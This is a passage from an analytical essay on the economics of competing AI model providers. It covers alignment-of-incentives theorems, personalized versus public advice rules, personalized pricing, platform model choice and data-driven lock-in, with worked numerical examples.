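If ε_U = 0.02, ε_P = 0.01, and two providers each have w = 0.5 and λ = 0.25 for this doctor, then μ_i is 2 + 2 = 4, and she loses at most 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. If both providers care less about her, with λ = 0.05, μ_i is 20 and the possible loss grows to 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44. An error of 0.01 in describing a provider's utility is 4% of λ in the first case and 20% in the second, where the provider could have a good reason not to compete for her that the description misses. The guarantee is therefore weaker for users whom the providers weigh lightly, such as a doctor who writes few prescriptions.

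In a large market, almost every user is in that position. If each F_ji runs from 0 to 1, a provider's weights cannot add up to much more than 1, because its utility also runs from 0 to 1. A provider with a hundred equally important users can give each a weight of only about 0.01, and an ε_P of 0.01 then makes the guarantee worthless. With a million users, keeping this part of the loss to 0.1 would require an ε_P of about one in 20 million.

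However, the proof requires only that this doctor's action be separable from everyone else's. The error that matters is therefore the part of the provider's utility in which her action interacts with theirs, since how the other users' actions combine with one another makes no difference to her. That part may well shrink along with the provider's stake in her.

A more practical problem is that tailoring a model to a user takes resources, while the theorem assumes that providers act on any gain, however small. If they change an offer only when they would gain more than κ, then by the same proof the guarantee falls by a further κμ_i. With κ = 0.01, that is another 0.04 in the first case above and 0.20 in the second.

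### Other providers and new users

The theorem holds as long as some group of providers, T, satisfies Weak Market Alignment, even if the other providers don't. The benchmark then uses the information shared within T. Suppose a third company launches a model designed to sell a useless supplement. The company isn't included in the weighted sums, so its motives don't affect the proof. It can win a doctor only by offering her more than its rivals do. If she were still far below her benchmark, the life insurer or the home-care company could gain by making her a better offer. This assumes that she can judge the offers, which is harder if a model can use detailed information about her to flatter her.

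A larger group T makes it easier to match a user's utility with a weighted sum, but its members may have less information in common. Since the theorem holds for every group that meets the condition, the user gets the best of the resulting guarantees.

New users do not weaken the guarantees of existing ones either. Collina and colleagues model a newcomer by changing each provider's utility to

(1 − β_j) U_j(a_1, ..., a_n, y) + β_j f(a_(n+1), y)

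where β_j is between 0 and 1 and f can be any function of the newcomer's action and the state. Suppose the newcomer is a doctor who treats a different disease and cares mainly about price, in which neither company has a stake. The theorem promises her nothing. But when a provider considers changing its offer to one of the original doctors, the newcomer's action stays the same and drops out, like everyone else's. The factor 1 − β_j shrinks the provider's stake in the original doctors and the error ε_P in the same proportion, so their guarantee is unchanged. (If providers have to offer everybody the same model, a newcomer can destroy guarantees that the others had.)

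If β_j is 0.9, the provider's stake in each original doctor falls to a tenth of what it was, but tailoring a better model for that doctor costs as much as before. A company that wins one enormous customer might then neglect small ones, even though their guarantee still holds under the theorem.

### When one user's action matters because of another's

Separability is plausible for a drug maker that counts prescriptions, since each one adds the same profit whatever other doctors do. Collina and colleagues also mention providers that care how many people vote for a candidate. But a sponsor who wants the candidate to win cares about one person's vote only if it could change the result. Suppose there are many voters and the sponsor's payoff is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Any approximation of that payoff by a sum of separate terms, one for each voter, is then off by nearly 0.5 for some combination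 of votes.

An example shows what can go wrong. Two drug wholesalers supply a practice that has two doctors with one patient each. Each patient needs drug A or drug B with equal probability, independently of the other, and both wholesalers know which drug each patient needs. Each doctor wants only to prescribe the right drug for her own patient. Each wholesaler values every correct prescription at 0.15 and gets another 0.7 if both doctors prescribe the same drug, because it then has to stock only one.

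For each doctor considered alone, both wholesalers want exactly what she wants, so the second part of Weak Market Alignment holds with no error. But separability fails because the value of one doctor prescribing A depends on whether her colleague does too. The best approximation that treats the doctors separately is off by 0.35.

Suppose each wholesaler offers both doctors models that recommend B if both patients need B and A otherwise. A doctor who hears "A" has a two-thirds chance that it is right, so she follows the advice. Each doctor prescribes the right drug 75% of the time, although a model built for her alone would get it right every time. Each wholesaler gets 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 = 0.925, which is the most it could get from any pair of models. If one wholesaler instead offered one doctor a model that always recommended the right drug, the two doctors would prescribe the same drug less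 often, and that wholesaler's payoff would fall to about 0.79. Neither wholesaler has any reason to change its models, so this is an equilibrium. Competition doesn't help the doctors because both wholesalers want them to prescribe the same drug.

Interests of this kind are a standard subject in research on a single sender with many receivers. *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016), for example, shows that a sender's best payoff can be computed efficiently whenever it depends only on how many receivers act, as it does for a sponsor who wants to win an election. How far separability holds for competing AI providers is an open empirical question. The experiments by Collina and colleagues don't test this, because they define each provider's utility as an average over users, which is separable by construction.

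### The comparison with personalized prices

Economists have similarly asked whether customers are better off when each seller can quote every customer a different price. They are not better off with a monopolist, since it can charge each customer exactly what the product is worth to her, but they can be when firms compete. Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, studied two competing firms and found that both set personalized prices in the only equilibrium, even though their profits may be higher with uniform prices.

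Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, give a simple version of the model. Customers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with a firm at each end. Production costs nothing, and a customer at point x values the first firm's product at V − x and the second firm's at V − (1 − x). With uniform prices, both firms charge 1. With personalized prices, the firms compete for each customer separately. A customer at 0.2 values the first firm's product 0.6 more than the second's. The second firm is willing to cut her price to zero, its cost, so the first can charge her at most 0.6. In general, a customer pays the difference between her two valuations, which averages 0.5 across the line. Nobody pays more than under uniform pricing, and total profits fall by half.

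Collina and colleagues cite this result as a parallel to their own and say that it drives prices down to marginal cost. In this model, only the customer exactly in the middle pays marginal cost, and all the others pay extra for the product they prefer. Rhodes and Zhou show that each customer ends up as well off as if she had bought her second choice at cost. The AI theorem resembles this more precise statement, because a user's guarantee depends on what several providers could all offer her, and a provider with better information than its rivals may keep the advantage for itself.

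Personalized prices can help or hurt customers when firms compete. Rhodes and Zhou find that, under a standard assumption about the distribution of tastes, customers gain as a group if everyone would buy something at uniform prices, although those with a strong preference for one product may pay more. If enough customers would buy nothing at uniform prices, personalized prices can raise profits and leave customers worse off overall. One reason is that some customers value only one product above its cost, so its seller has a monopoly over them and knows exactly what they would pay. In three examples with two firms, customers lose as a group once the share who would not buy at uniform prices exceeds about 18%, 24% or 29%, depending on how tastes are distributed.

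The separate contest for each user is the part of this that carries over to AI models. A firm with a uniform price can't attract a distant customer without also charging its nearby customers less. With personalized offers, it can lower the price for the distant customer alone. Similarly, a provider in the personalized game can improve its offer to one doctor without changing what her colleagues do.

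Some users are also like a customer with only one serious supplier. Only one provider has any stake in the user's goals, or only one holds the information she needs. In the first case, the group T has to consist of that provider alone, which must then share her goals. In the second, any larger group has little useful information in common, so her benchmark is low. The theorem still holds in both cases but guarantees her very little.

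Uneven access to data is another shared problem. Rhodes and Zhou find that customers can be worse off when only some firms can personalize prices than when all or none can, partly because those firms use low prices to attract customers who prefer a rival's product. The AI theorem requires every provider in T to be able to offer each user her ideal rule. If one company has stored years of a user's conversations and the others know nothing about her, the others may be unable to offer her that rule.

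The theorem limits how much worse a user's decisions can be than with a model built for her, but it doesn't limit what she pays for the advice. Better advice can benefit both the user and the provider, while her payment is a pure transfer to the provider. A company that also personalized its subscription fees could give her excellent advice and charge her most of what it was worth.

The theorem also doesn't cover providers that compete repeatedly. Thisse and Vives (1992), in *Basing Point Pricing*, point out that personalized prices make a single round of competition fierce but can help firms collude over many rounds, because each can threaten to punish the others severely for breaking the agreement. AI companies release new models repeatedly, so the insurer and the home-care company might learn to stop competing for each other's favoured doctors.

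Both theories also assume that customers don't pass on what they are offered. Thisse and Vives rule out resale because a customer with a low price could otherwise buy for everyone else. Resale is difficult for a heavy product like cement, but a doctor can easily forward a model's answer to a colleague. If she does, a provider that improves its offer to her also changes what her colleague knows, so it can no longer treat the two separately. The more freely users share answers, the closer the market comes to one in which every provider has to offer everyone the same model.

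## Many users, one model for everybody

Some providers can't tailor a model to each user even if they want to. A company that publishes a model's weights gives everybody the same file, and a company that sells access without an account knows nothing about a user except what she types. Collina and colleagues represent these markets with the anonymous game. It has the same steps as the personalized game, except that each provider commits to a single conversation rule, which all users can see and use. Each user still chooses one provider and acts on her own. (Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it for her own purposes, which the game leaves out.)

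A single rule can give users different answers, because it can respond to what each user writes. But a better offer to one user is now open to all of them, so the argument that treated each user separately no longer works.

### A market in which silence pays

Suppose an infection is going around in two towns, and exactly one of six drugs works against the current strain. Each town has one doctor. A doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right drug, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.2 for referring her patients to a hospital. Two hospital groups have laboratories that can identify the strain, and each offers a model. The first group has a contract that rewards it when the doctor in the first town prescribes the right drug, and it owns the hospital that takes referrals from the second town. The second group has the contract in the second town and the hospital for the first. Each group values a correct prescription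 in its contract town at 1/3 and a referral from the other town at 2/3. (The structure of the payoffs comes from Collina and colleagues; the story and the particular numbers are illustrative.)

A doctor who guesses among six drugs gets 1/6 on average, or about 0.17, which is less than the 0.2 she gets by referring, so without advice she refers her patients. If neither model reveals anything, both doctors refer and each group gets 2/3. If one group switches to a model that names the right drug, both doctors use it, because they see the same offers and want the same thing. That group then gains 1/3 in one town and loses 2/3 in the other. Partial disclosure also leaves the group worse off. If the doctors prescribe instead of referring in a share p of cases, the group gets at most p/3 + 2(1 − p)/3, which is 2/3 − p/3. Revealing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, and it leaves each doctor with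 0.2 instead of 1.

Weak Market Alignment holds here with no error, because each doctor's utility equals what one group wants from her plus 0.2 times what the other wants from her. In the personalized game, she would therefore get a utility of 1 in every equilibrium. Collina and colleagues prove that with enough drugs and a low enough utility from a referral, the doctors' utility in the silent equilibrium can be arbitrarily close to 0 while the benchmark stays at 1.

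The problem comes from the groups, since the two doctors agree about everything. Each group wants one doctor to know the answer but cares twice as much about keeping it from the other. If each group valued the prescription at 2/3 and the referral at 1/3, it would disclose everything.

Two further points about the example are not in the paper. First, full disclosure by both groups is also an equilibrium, as it is whenever providers hold the same evidence. So is any arrangement in which both groups disclose the answer in the same randomly chosen share of cases. Second, silence is the equilibrium to expect, as with the two insurers who wanted to hold down costs, because each group gets 2/3 under silence and 1/3 under full disclosure. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) points out that full disclosure may likewise be a bad equilibrium for the senders when several of them address one receiver.

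Personalization would end the silence. Suppose each group could inform the doctor in its contract town without informing the other doctor. The table shows what a group would then get.

| | The other group reveals nothing | The other group informs the doctor in its contract town |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 2/3 | 0 |
| Informs the doctor in its contract town | 1 | 1/3 |

Each group does better by informing its doctor, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1/3 instead of the 2/3 they would each get if both stayed silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that personalized prices can create for competing firms. Providers in such a market would therefore gain from anything that stopped all of them from personalizing. Here, a joint promise not to profile users would double both groups' payoffs and leave each doctor 0.8 worse off, even though it might look like a concession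 to privacy.

If the doctors talk to each other, personalization may not be enough. Suppose each tells her colleague a share s of the answers she gets. A group that informs one doctor privately now gets 1/3 + 2(1 − s)/3, which beats the 2/3 from silence only if s is below one half. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) describes the same weakness in private messages generally, where a single leaked message, such as a cautious advertisement meant for a sceptical customer, can drastically change what other people believe and do.

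### Public and private messages

Earlier research on speaking to people together or separately mostly concerns a single speaker. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a speaker who can lie without penalty and whose statements can't be verified. They showed that a second audience can make what the speaker tells the first more or less credible. *Lobbying with two audiences* instead studies statements that the speaker can prove. In some cases, which it calls "mutual subversion", the speaker reveals everything to each listener in private but not to both in public. The speaker is always better off speaking in public in these cases.

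The hospital groups are in much the same position, except that they reveal everything in private only when they compete. Without a rival, the first group would inform the doctor in the first town, leave the other doctor with her 0.2, and collect the full payoff of 1.

Collina and colleagues compare the anonymous game to *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), in which a politician wants a group of voters to approve a proposal and can commission a study whose results everybody sees. One example has three voters and three equally likely states. In each state, the proposal is worth 1.1 to one voter and −1 to each of the other two. Without a study, every voter expects −0.3 and votes no. With full information, the two losers vote it down. But the politician can design a study that always identifies one of the two losers and reveals nothing else. Each of the other two voters then has an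 even chance of getting 1.1 or −1, expects 0.05, and votes yes. The proposal always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

Here, as in the anonymous game, one public message has to work on several people at once. But majority rule also binds each voter to what the others decide, so a public message can leave all of them worse off than no message. A doctor who decides for herself can ignore a useless model, so a public message can't leave her below the 0.2 she would get on her own. A hospital committee that has to choose one drug for everybody would face the same risk as the voters. Alonso and Câmara show that requiring unanimity removes this risk, because a politician who needs every vote can't leave any voter worse off on average.

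Private messages to voters don't solve the problem either. In *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), the sender persuades each voter separately. The sender's best strategy creates several possible winning coalitions, and a voter can't tell from her own message which one she is in.

Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study a case without a vote. A sender wants people to adopt a product and can send a private signal to each person, who then decides for herself. A lone sender can't lose by having private channels, because it can always send the same message through all of them. They identify the exact condition under which a public signal is as good for the sender as any private ones. They also find that if each additional adopter is worth more to the sender when others adopt too, its best policy is to make its recommendations to adopt coincide as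 much as possible. The two wholesalers who wanted both doctors to prescribe the same drug relied on a similar correlation.

When there are several senders, private channels can make all of them worse off, as the hospital groups' table shows. So we can't infer much from results about one sender about whether competing providers would choose to personalize.

### Providers that want their users to succeed

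To protect users in the anonymous game, Collina and colleagues assume more about the providers. Strong Market Alignment requires that the utility of each relevant provider is approximately a weighted sum of the users' own utilities:

|U_j(a_1, ..., a_n, y) − (λ_j1 u_1(a_1, y) + ... + λ_jn u_n(a_n, y) + c_j)| ≤ ε

No weight λ may be negative, and every user must have a positive weight with at least one of these providers. As before, the condition has to hold only for some group of providers, T.

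The strong condition requires each provider's utility to be close to a weighted sum of the users' own utilities, whereas the weak condition combines what the providers want from a user to approximate her utility. A provider that meets the strong condition may care far more about some users than others, and not at all about a few, but apart from the error ε, it can't want any of them to fail. The hospital groups clearly violate this condition, since each wants one doctor to stay ignorant. Even the best-fitting weighted sum of the doctors' utilities differs from a group's utility by about 0.37 at some outcome.

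Strong Market Alignment implies the weak version. If a provider's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities, it splits into one part per user, and each user's part is her own utility. A weighted sum of such parts can therefore reproduce her utility exactly.

The weak condition does not imply the strong one. The life insurer and the home-care company satisfied the weak condition, but neither satisfies the strong one. The insurer cares only about survival, but every weighted sum of the doctors' utilities includes comfort, because both doctors value it.

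Collina and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which the users' utilities depend only on the users' actions, while each provider's utility also depends on the state. If both users take the highest action, one provider gets 0 in one state and 1 in another, while the users' utilities stay the same. Any weighted sum of the users' utilities therefore also stays the same, so it differs from the provider's utility by at least 0.5 in one of the two states. A constant of 0.5 would do no worse, so the users' utilities don't help describe what the provider wants, even though the weak condition holds exactly.

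### When one rule is best for everyone

Strong Market Alignment leads to a simple guarantee if each provider in T has what Collina and colleagues call a user-dominant conversation rule, which serves every user at least as well as any other rule the provider could offer. Full disclosure is one example. If two doctors with different priorities know everything the provider knows, each can make their best decision, even if those decisions differ.

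Let b_i be user i's benchmark, V_i her expected utility in any equilibrium, and λ_i the largest weight that any provider in T places on her. Then

V_i ≥ b_i − 2ε/λ_i

Suppose she were further below her benchmark than this. The provider that cares most about her could then switch to its user-dominant rule. She would move to that provider, and her gain multiplied by her weight λ_i would exceed 2ε. No other user would lose, since those already using this provider would get a rule at least as good and the rest could stay where they were. The weighted sum of the users' utilities would therefore rise by more than 2ε. The provider's utility is within ε of this sum both before and after the switch, so the provider would gain by switching, which is impossible in equilibrium.

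With ε = 0.02, the user loses at most 0.08 if λ_i = 0.5, but if λ_i = 0.05 the bound is 0.8, which is nearly worthless. As in the personalized game, users with little weight get a weak guarantee, but here the whole error counts because the switch can change what all users do. If a provider cares equally about a hundred users, keeping the loss to 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.0005.

Competition matters much less in this proof than in the earlier ones, which had to add up the inequalities of several providers with different slants. This proof needs only one provider that wants the user to do well, and if that provider gives some weight to every user, it would disclose even without rivals. Having several providers still helps because a single one may neglect some users almost entirely, as many of the models in Collina and colleagues' survey data do. With several, one might care mostly about rural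 doctors and another about urban ones, and each doctor needs only one provider that wants her to do well.

### Asking users what they want

A user-dominant rule may not exist if conversations are short. In the earlier example of two doctors and three kinds of patient, one doctor needs to know whether the strong treatment adds more than 10 points of survival, and the other whether it adds more than 40. A model that can give only one yes-or-no answer can't separate all three kinds of patient, so the best rule for one doctor is not the best for the other.

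The solution is to let the doctor first say which question she wants answered. Collina and colleagues prove that, more generally, a provider can use the first round of a conversation to ask the user her type and the remaining rounds to follow whichever rule based on shared information is best for that type. There must be enough possible messages for each user to identify herself. The user has no reason to lie, because every answer leads to a rule of this kind with the same length, and the truthful answer leads to the one that is best for her.

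No provider needs to use such a rule in equilibrium. The threat that one could switch to it guarantees each user her benchmark for a conversation one round shorter, minus at most

Δ_j × (the sum of provider j's weights on all other users)/λ_ji + 2ε/λ_ji

for whichever provider j makes this loss smallest. Δ_j is the most that any user could lose by going from the best full-length rule that provider j could offer her to the best shared rule that is one round shorter. It appears because users who already have an excellent rule from provider j might lose a round when it switches, and the provider weighs their losses against the gain to the neglected user.

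The possible loss from that round grows with the number of users. Suppose ε is 0, the provider weighs everyone equally, and Δ_j is 0.01. A user can then lose up to 0.09 if there are ten users, and up to 0.99 if there are a hundred. Collina and colleagues note that one more round often adds little value when conversations are long, so Δ_j is often small. This is reasonable if all providers have the same evidence, but the full-length rule may use everything provider j knows, while the shorter one may use only what is shared. If provider j has much better evidence than the others, Δ_j stays large however long the conversation is.

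When messages have no length limit, asking users for their private information may be unnecessary. *Persuasion Of A Privately Informed Receiver* (2016) considers one sender and a receiver who has a private type and two possible actions. Under certain linearity assumptions, whatever the sender can achieve by asking for the receiver's type, it can also achieve by using the same disclosure policy for every type.

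In practice, a user's first message often makes this extra round unnecessary. A doctor who writes that her patient puts comfort first and pays for his own medicine has already given most of the information a model needs to serve her, without spending extra time. If she only asks which drug is best, she will have to answer a follow-up question or get a recommendation based on a guess.

Even without user accounts, a language model can treat users differently by guessing their demographics from implicit cues in the conversation. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched conversations with and without such cues in five models. The cues changed the models' recommendations, and the changes correlated with a signal in the models' internal activity, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal often suppressed the effect better than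 instructing the model to ignore demographics.

But these guesses are a poor substitute for asking. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that highly explicit cues led to stronger bias than implicit ones. In one of its examples, a model's answer for a male user depended on whether the prompt stated his gender or only gave his name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels on healthcare, salary and legal questions, and the cues led to inconsistent conclusions. Demographics are also a weak guide to a user's type, which in the theorem means her goals and her own evidence. A doctor's name or dialect reveals little about how she weighs comfort against survival.

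Asking also works only if the provider wants to help whoever answers. Suppose the first hospital group tried to leave the silent equilibrium with a model that asked each doctor which town she was in and named the right drug only to the doctor in the first. The doctor in the second town would claim to be in the first, and the group would be back to informing both. The group could do better with a cue that a user can't easily fake, such as her location. If the cue identified each doctor's town correctly with probability r, the group would get r by answering only those who seemed to be in the first town, which is more than the 2/3 it gets from silence if r is above 2/3. Both doctors could then benefit from a market in which models recognise users without being told who they are.

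### When a new user arrives

Unlike in the personalized game, a new user here can weaken the other users' guarantees, even if Strong Market Alignment held exactly before she joined. Collina and colleagues prove this using an example with one provider and, at first, one user.

A doctor can prescribe one of two drugs, each equally likely to be the right one, or refer the patient. She gets 1 for the right drug, 0 for the wrong one and 2/3 for a referral. The provider's utility is half of hers, so it tells her which drug is right and she gets 1. Then a second doctor arrives with the same goals and the same lack of information. The provider shifts half of its weight to her and wants her only to refer, so its utility is now a quarter of the first doctor's, plus 1/2 if the second doctor refers. If it discloses the right drug, both doctors prescribe it and the provider gets 1/4. If it reveals nothing,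 both refer and it gets 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. It therefore reveals nothing, and the first doctor's utility falls from 1 to 2/3 although nothing about her has changed.

The example has a single provider, so it doesn't show how a newcomer would affect users in a competitive market. Adding a second provider with the same interests as the first wouldn't necessarily help, because silence by both would be an equilibrium for the same reason. But if the second provider differs only in putting less than one-seventh of its weight on the newcomer, it prefers disclosure to silence. The first provider can't stop it from informing the doctors, so both doctors get 1 in every equilibrium.

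## Providers that compete for customers and revenue

The guarantees so far concern providers that care what users do. A company that sells subscriptions to doctors and has no stake in any drug has no such reason to slant its advice. Its interests still conflict with the doctors', because good answers cost money to produce and the company wants to charge as much as it can. Ordinary competition for customers can resolve this conflict in the users' favour.

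Suppose a careful model is worth 50 a month to a doctor and costs 12 to run for her, while a quick model is worth 30 and costs 4. (Prices and numbers of customers in this section are illustrative unless a source is given.) A company without rivals would sell her the careful model for just under 50, leaving her almost no better off. Now suppose two companies with the same costs compete. If one offers the quick model for 10, she gains 20. The other can offer the careful model for 25, so that she gains 25 and the company still earns 13. The companies then undercut each other until the careful model sells for about 12. She gains about 38, the most any company could give her without making a loss.

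This argument assumes less about the providers than the earlier theorems did, since their interests don't have to differ. The two insurers who wanted the same thing from the doctor both stayed silent. Two subscription companies with identical aims still bid against each other, because each wants her subscription fee for itself. Differences among users don't matter either, provided that a company can make each user a separate offer at no extra cost. For example, a doctor who prefers the quick model can buy it for 4.

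However, this argument requires more of the market. Users have to recognise the better model and be able to leave a bad one easily. If they reward flattery, competition will produce flattery. Companies have to be able to serve one more kind of user without spending much, and they have to keep competing instead of colluding.

### When each platform picks one model

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies a market in which companies can't make each user a separate offer. Developers supply a pool of models, each platform picks one of them, and users pick a platform. Canva, for example, is a design platform that offers its customers image models built by other companies.

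Users come in several types. Write π_θ for the share of users who belong to type θ, and S_m(θ) for the average score that they give to the output of model m. Each user goes to the platform with the highest score for her type, and platforms that tie split that type equally. If platform i picks model m and attracts a fraction p_i(θ) of type θ, its payoff is

U_i = Σ_θ π_θ p_i(θ) S_m(θ)

A platform therefore wants many users and earns more from satisfied ones. The model has no prices, and everybody uses some platform.

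In one of the paper's examples, there are two platforms and two equally common types of user, who score three models as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

At first, only Models 1 and 2 exist. One platform picks Model 1, attracts all type A users and earns 0.45. The other picks Model 2, attracts all type B users and earns 0.40. Neither would gain by copying the other, and the average user gets 0.85. One platform keeps offering Model 1, even though its average score is much lower than Model 2's, because half the users like it best.

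Then a developer releases Model 3. The first platform adopts it because type A users like it slightly better than Model 1. The second platform would earn 0.40 if it kept Model 2 and served all type B users, but 0.42 if it switched to Model 3 and served half of all users, so it switches too. Type A users gain 0.01, type B users lose 0.03, and the average falls to 0.84, although a better model has entered the market. If the second platform had kept Model 2, the average would have been 0.855.

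The example shows that a new model can hurt users, but the loss is only about 1%. The result also depends on each platform offering a single model, and Wei and colleagues note that their framework extends to platforms with several. If a platform could add Model 2 for free, it would win all of type B from a rival that offered only Model 3, so both platforms would offer both models and every user would get her favourite. As in the games with influence-seeking providers, users who disagree do better when a provider can give them different things.

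Smaller groups are also more likely to be served when there are more platforms. If N platforms all use the same model, each gets 1/N of the users. A platform that switches to a model that serves a neglected group gets all of that group. So if scores are broadly similar, a group can expect a platform of its own once its share of users exceeds about 1/N, which is a half with two platforms and a tenth with ten.

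Wei and colleagues instead give a threshold that doesn't depend on N: if a majority type is large enough relative to the differences in scores, all platforms stay with the majority's favourite. This result can't be right in general. Suppose three platforms use a model that everybody scores at 0.5, while two thirds of users score an alternative at 0.4 and the rest score it at 0.6. The majority just meets the stated threshold of 2/3. But a platform that switched to the alternative would attract the remaining third of users and earn 0.20, compared with 0.17 for staying.

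The paper also gives an example in which a third platform raises the average score from 0.200 to 0.210. It reports a fall from 0.215, but the listed scores give a starting average of 0.200. The rise fits the paper's main simulations, in which users' average score rose as Wei and colleagues increased the number of platforms from one to six, though it never reached the best level that the available models allowed. These simulations used six types of user, with tastes such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, and five variants of an image generator. Each variant had extra training on two kinds of picture, such as ships and trucks, and two of the five shared the same pair, cats and dogs.

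With three platforms, adding a model made the market more varied only if it differed enough from the existing ones, while adding a strong model that closely resembled the leader made the platforms' choices more alike. Their choices also depended on who the users were. All three platforms chose the same cat-and-dog model for one mix of users, but they chose three different models when the mix included more people who wanted vehicles.

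Convergence isn't always bad for users. In a further test with four language models for coding, all three platforms picked the same model when five types of user were equally common. On the benchmark scores that Wei and colleagues list, that model was the best of the four for every type, so convergence didn't leave any of them worse off.

The market may also never settle. In another of the paper's examples, each of three models beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, so whichever models two platforms choose, one platform would do better by switching.

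### Fixed costs and minority tastes

Wei and colleagues take the pool of models as given in most of their analysis, but somebody has to pay for each model. Suppose 240 doctors want a model that puts patients' comfort first. They already have a free general model that is useful to them, but half of them would pay 40 a year for the specialised model and the other half would pay 20. Having the specialised model as well is therefore worth 120 × 40 + 120 × 20 = 7,200 a year to the doctors. Building and maintaining it costs 6,000 a year, and serving each extra doctor costs nothing.

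The model is worth more to the doctors than it costs to build, but no company will build it. At a price of 40, 120 doctors buy it, and at a price of 20, all 240 do. Either way, it brings in 4,800, which is less than it costs to build. More competition wouldn't help, because a second company would face the same cost and have to share the customers. A company that could charge each doctor what the model was worth to her would build it, which is one argument for personalized prices.

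If there were 400 such doctors in the same proportions, a price of 40 would bring in 8,000 and a company would build the model. Each doctor's access to a suitable product therefore depends on how many others share her taste. The economist Joel Waldfogel called this effect a "preference externality" in his research on local media, where people with widely shared tastes have more stations and papers to choose from. When fixed costs are high, a small group can lose in a market much as it would in a majority vote, even though markets can give different people different things.

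A related problem affects the people who do buy. In 1975, Michael Spence showed that a company with some control over its price chooses quality to suit its marginal customers, those close to leaving, instead of its average customer. Suppose a provider has 100 subscribers who each pay 100 a year, and ten of them would leave if the price rose at all. The provider can afford one of two equally expensive upgrades. Better citations are worth 10 to each of the 90 loyal subscribers and 1 to each of the other ten. A faster response is worth 3 to every subscriber.

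If the provider improves its citations, it can earn 10,100 by charging all 100 subscribers 101 each, or 9,900 by charging 110 and keeping only the loyal ones. If it makes responses faster instead, it can charge everyone 103 and earn 10,300. It therefore chooses speed, although subscribers value better citations at 910 in total and faster responses at 300.

AI may suffer less from both problems than newspapers or radio, because one model can serve people with different tastes. A doctor who writes "my patients put comfort first" at the start of a conversation may get most of what the specialised model would have offered, at no cost to the provider. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little more on new examples, costs much less than building one from scratch. If it reduced the cost of the comfort-first model from 6,000 to 600, a group of 30 doctors would be large enough to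 support it. When a model's weights are public, a hospital or a patients' charity can fine-tune it for its own members without asking the developer or expecting a profit.

Simulations by Wei and colleagues give a rough idea of the saving. The researchers trained their base image generator for 200 passes through its data. They then trained a new model to win users from the existing ones, which took about 20 passes. Their method added the expected number of users to the training objective. The new model displaced the best existing one and raised users' average score. A simpler method, which only changed the mix of training pictures, took more computation and lowered the average score.

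These techniques reduce the cost of adapting a model, but not the cost of developing the base model that all its versions share. If the base model knows little about a rare disease or a minority language, an instruction won't supply the missing knowledge, and somebody has to collect data for fine-tuning. The developer of the base model still decides what to improve next based on the larger market. If the best public models are less capable than the best private ones, members of a small group have to choose between a model that suits them and one that is better at everything else.

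### When quality depends on other users

A provider can also gain an advantage from the users it already has. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, model two platforms that learn from their users. Each platform commits to an algorithm that repeatedly recommends one of several options, such as treatments, and observes the result. It faces a bandit problem, in which trying an uncertain option may disappoint a user today but provides information that improves later recommendations.

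The users all have the same tastes. Each user picks one platform after seeing both platforms' algorithms and stays with it throughout. Each platform wants as many users as possible and judges an algorithm by the smallest number of users it might attract in any equilibrium of the users' choices. R_A(n) is the total benefit a user gets from algorithm A when n users, including her, supply the platform with data.

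When there is only one user, competition gives her the highest possible value of R_A(1) in every equilibrium, because if one platform offers her less than the best algorithm, the other can win her by offering the best one.

When there are several users and each platform learns only from its own users' data, a user may get much less than the market could give her. Suppose, for illustration, that the best algorithm is worth 60 to a user when it learns only from her and 90 when it learns from everybody. All the users are on one platform, whose inferior algorithm is worth 61 to each of them because it has everybody's data. The other platform can offer the best algorithm, but a user who moved there alone would get only 60. Nobody moves, although they would all get 90 if they moved together.

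Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if more data improves the algorithms and the range of algorithms is wide enough, every quality level from max R_A(1) to max R_A(N), here from 60 to 90, occurs in some equilibrium, and no equilibrium gives a user less than 60. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium will arise. But if one platform opens earlier and collects all the users, its rival can win them only by offering the first user who switches higher quality than she gets now. The early platform can therefore keep quality close to the minimum.

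Making the platforms share their data doesn't fully solve the problem. Each user then benefits from what others try, so she would prefer a platform that gave her the safe option and left the experiments to everyone else. If a platform experimented as much as was best for users as a group, it would lose them to one that experimented less. Jagadeesan and colleagues analyse a case with one safe and one risky option in which the two platforms choose the same algorithm. When users value later benefits as much as immediate ones, data sharing leads to a single level of quality, strictly between max R_A(1) and max R_A(N). This is better than the worst outcome with separate data but worse than the best.

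How much this applies to language models depends on where their quality comes from. Both platforms in the model may also have the same outside data, and the better that data is, the less users' data can add. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text that existed before it had any users, which should bring the 60 and the 90 closer together. The gap is likely to be larger for a medical model that learns from the results of the treatments it recommends, because nobody else has that data.

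The model also leaves out differences in taste. If users want different things, a doctor benefits mainly from the data of users with similar tastes, so a rival could match her current provider by attracting just that smaller group. A doctor with rare tastes would find few similar users on any platform.

### How people use competing models

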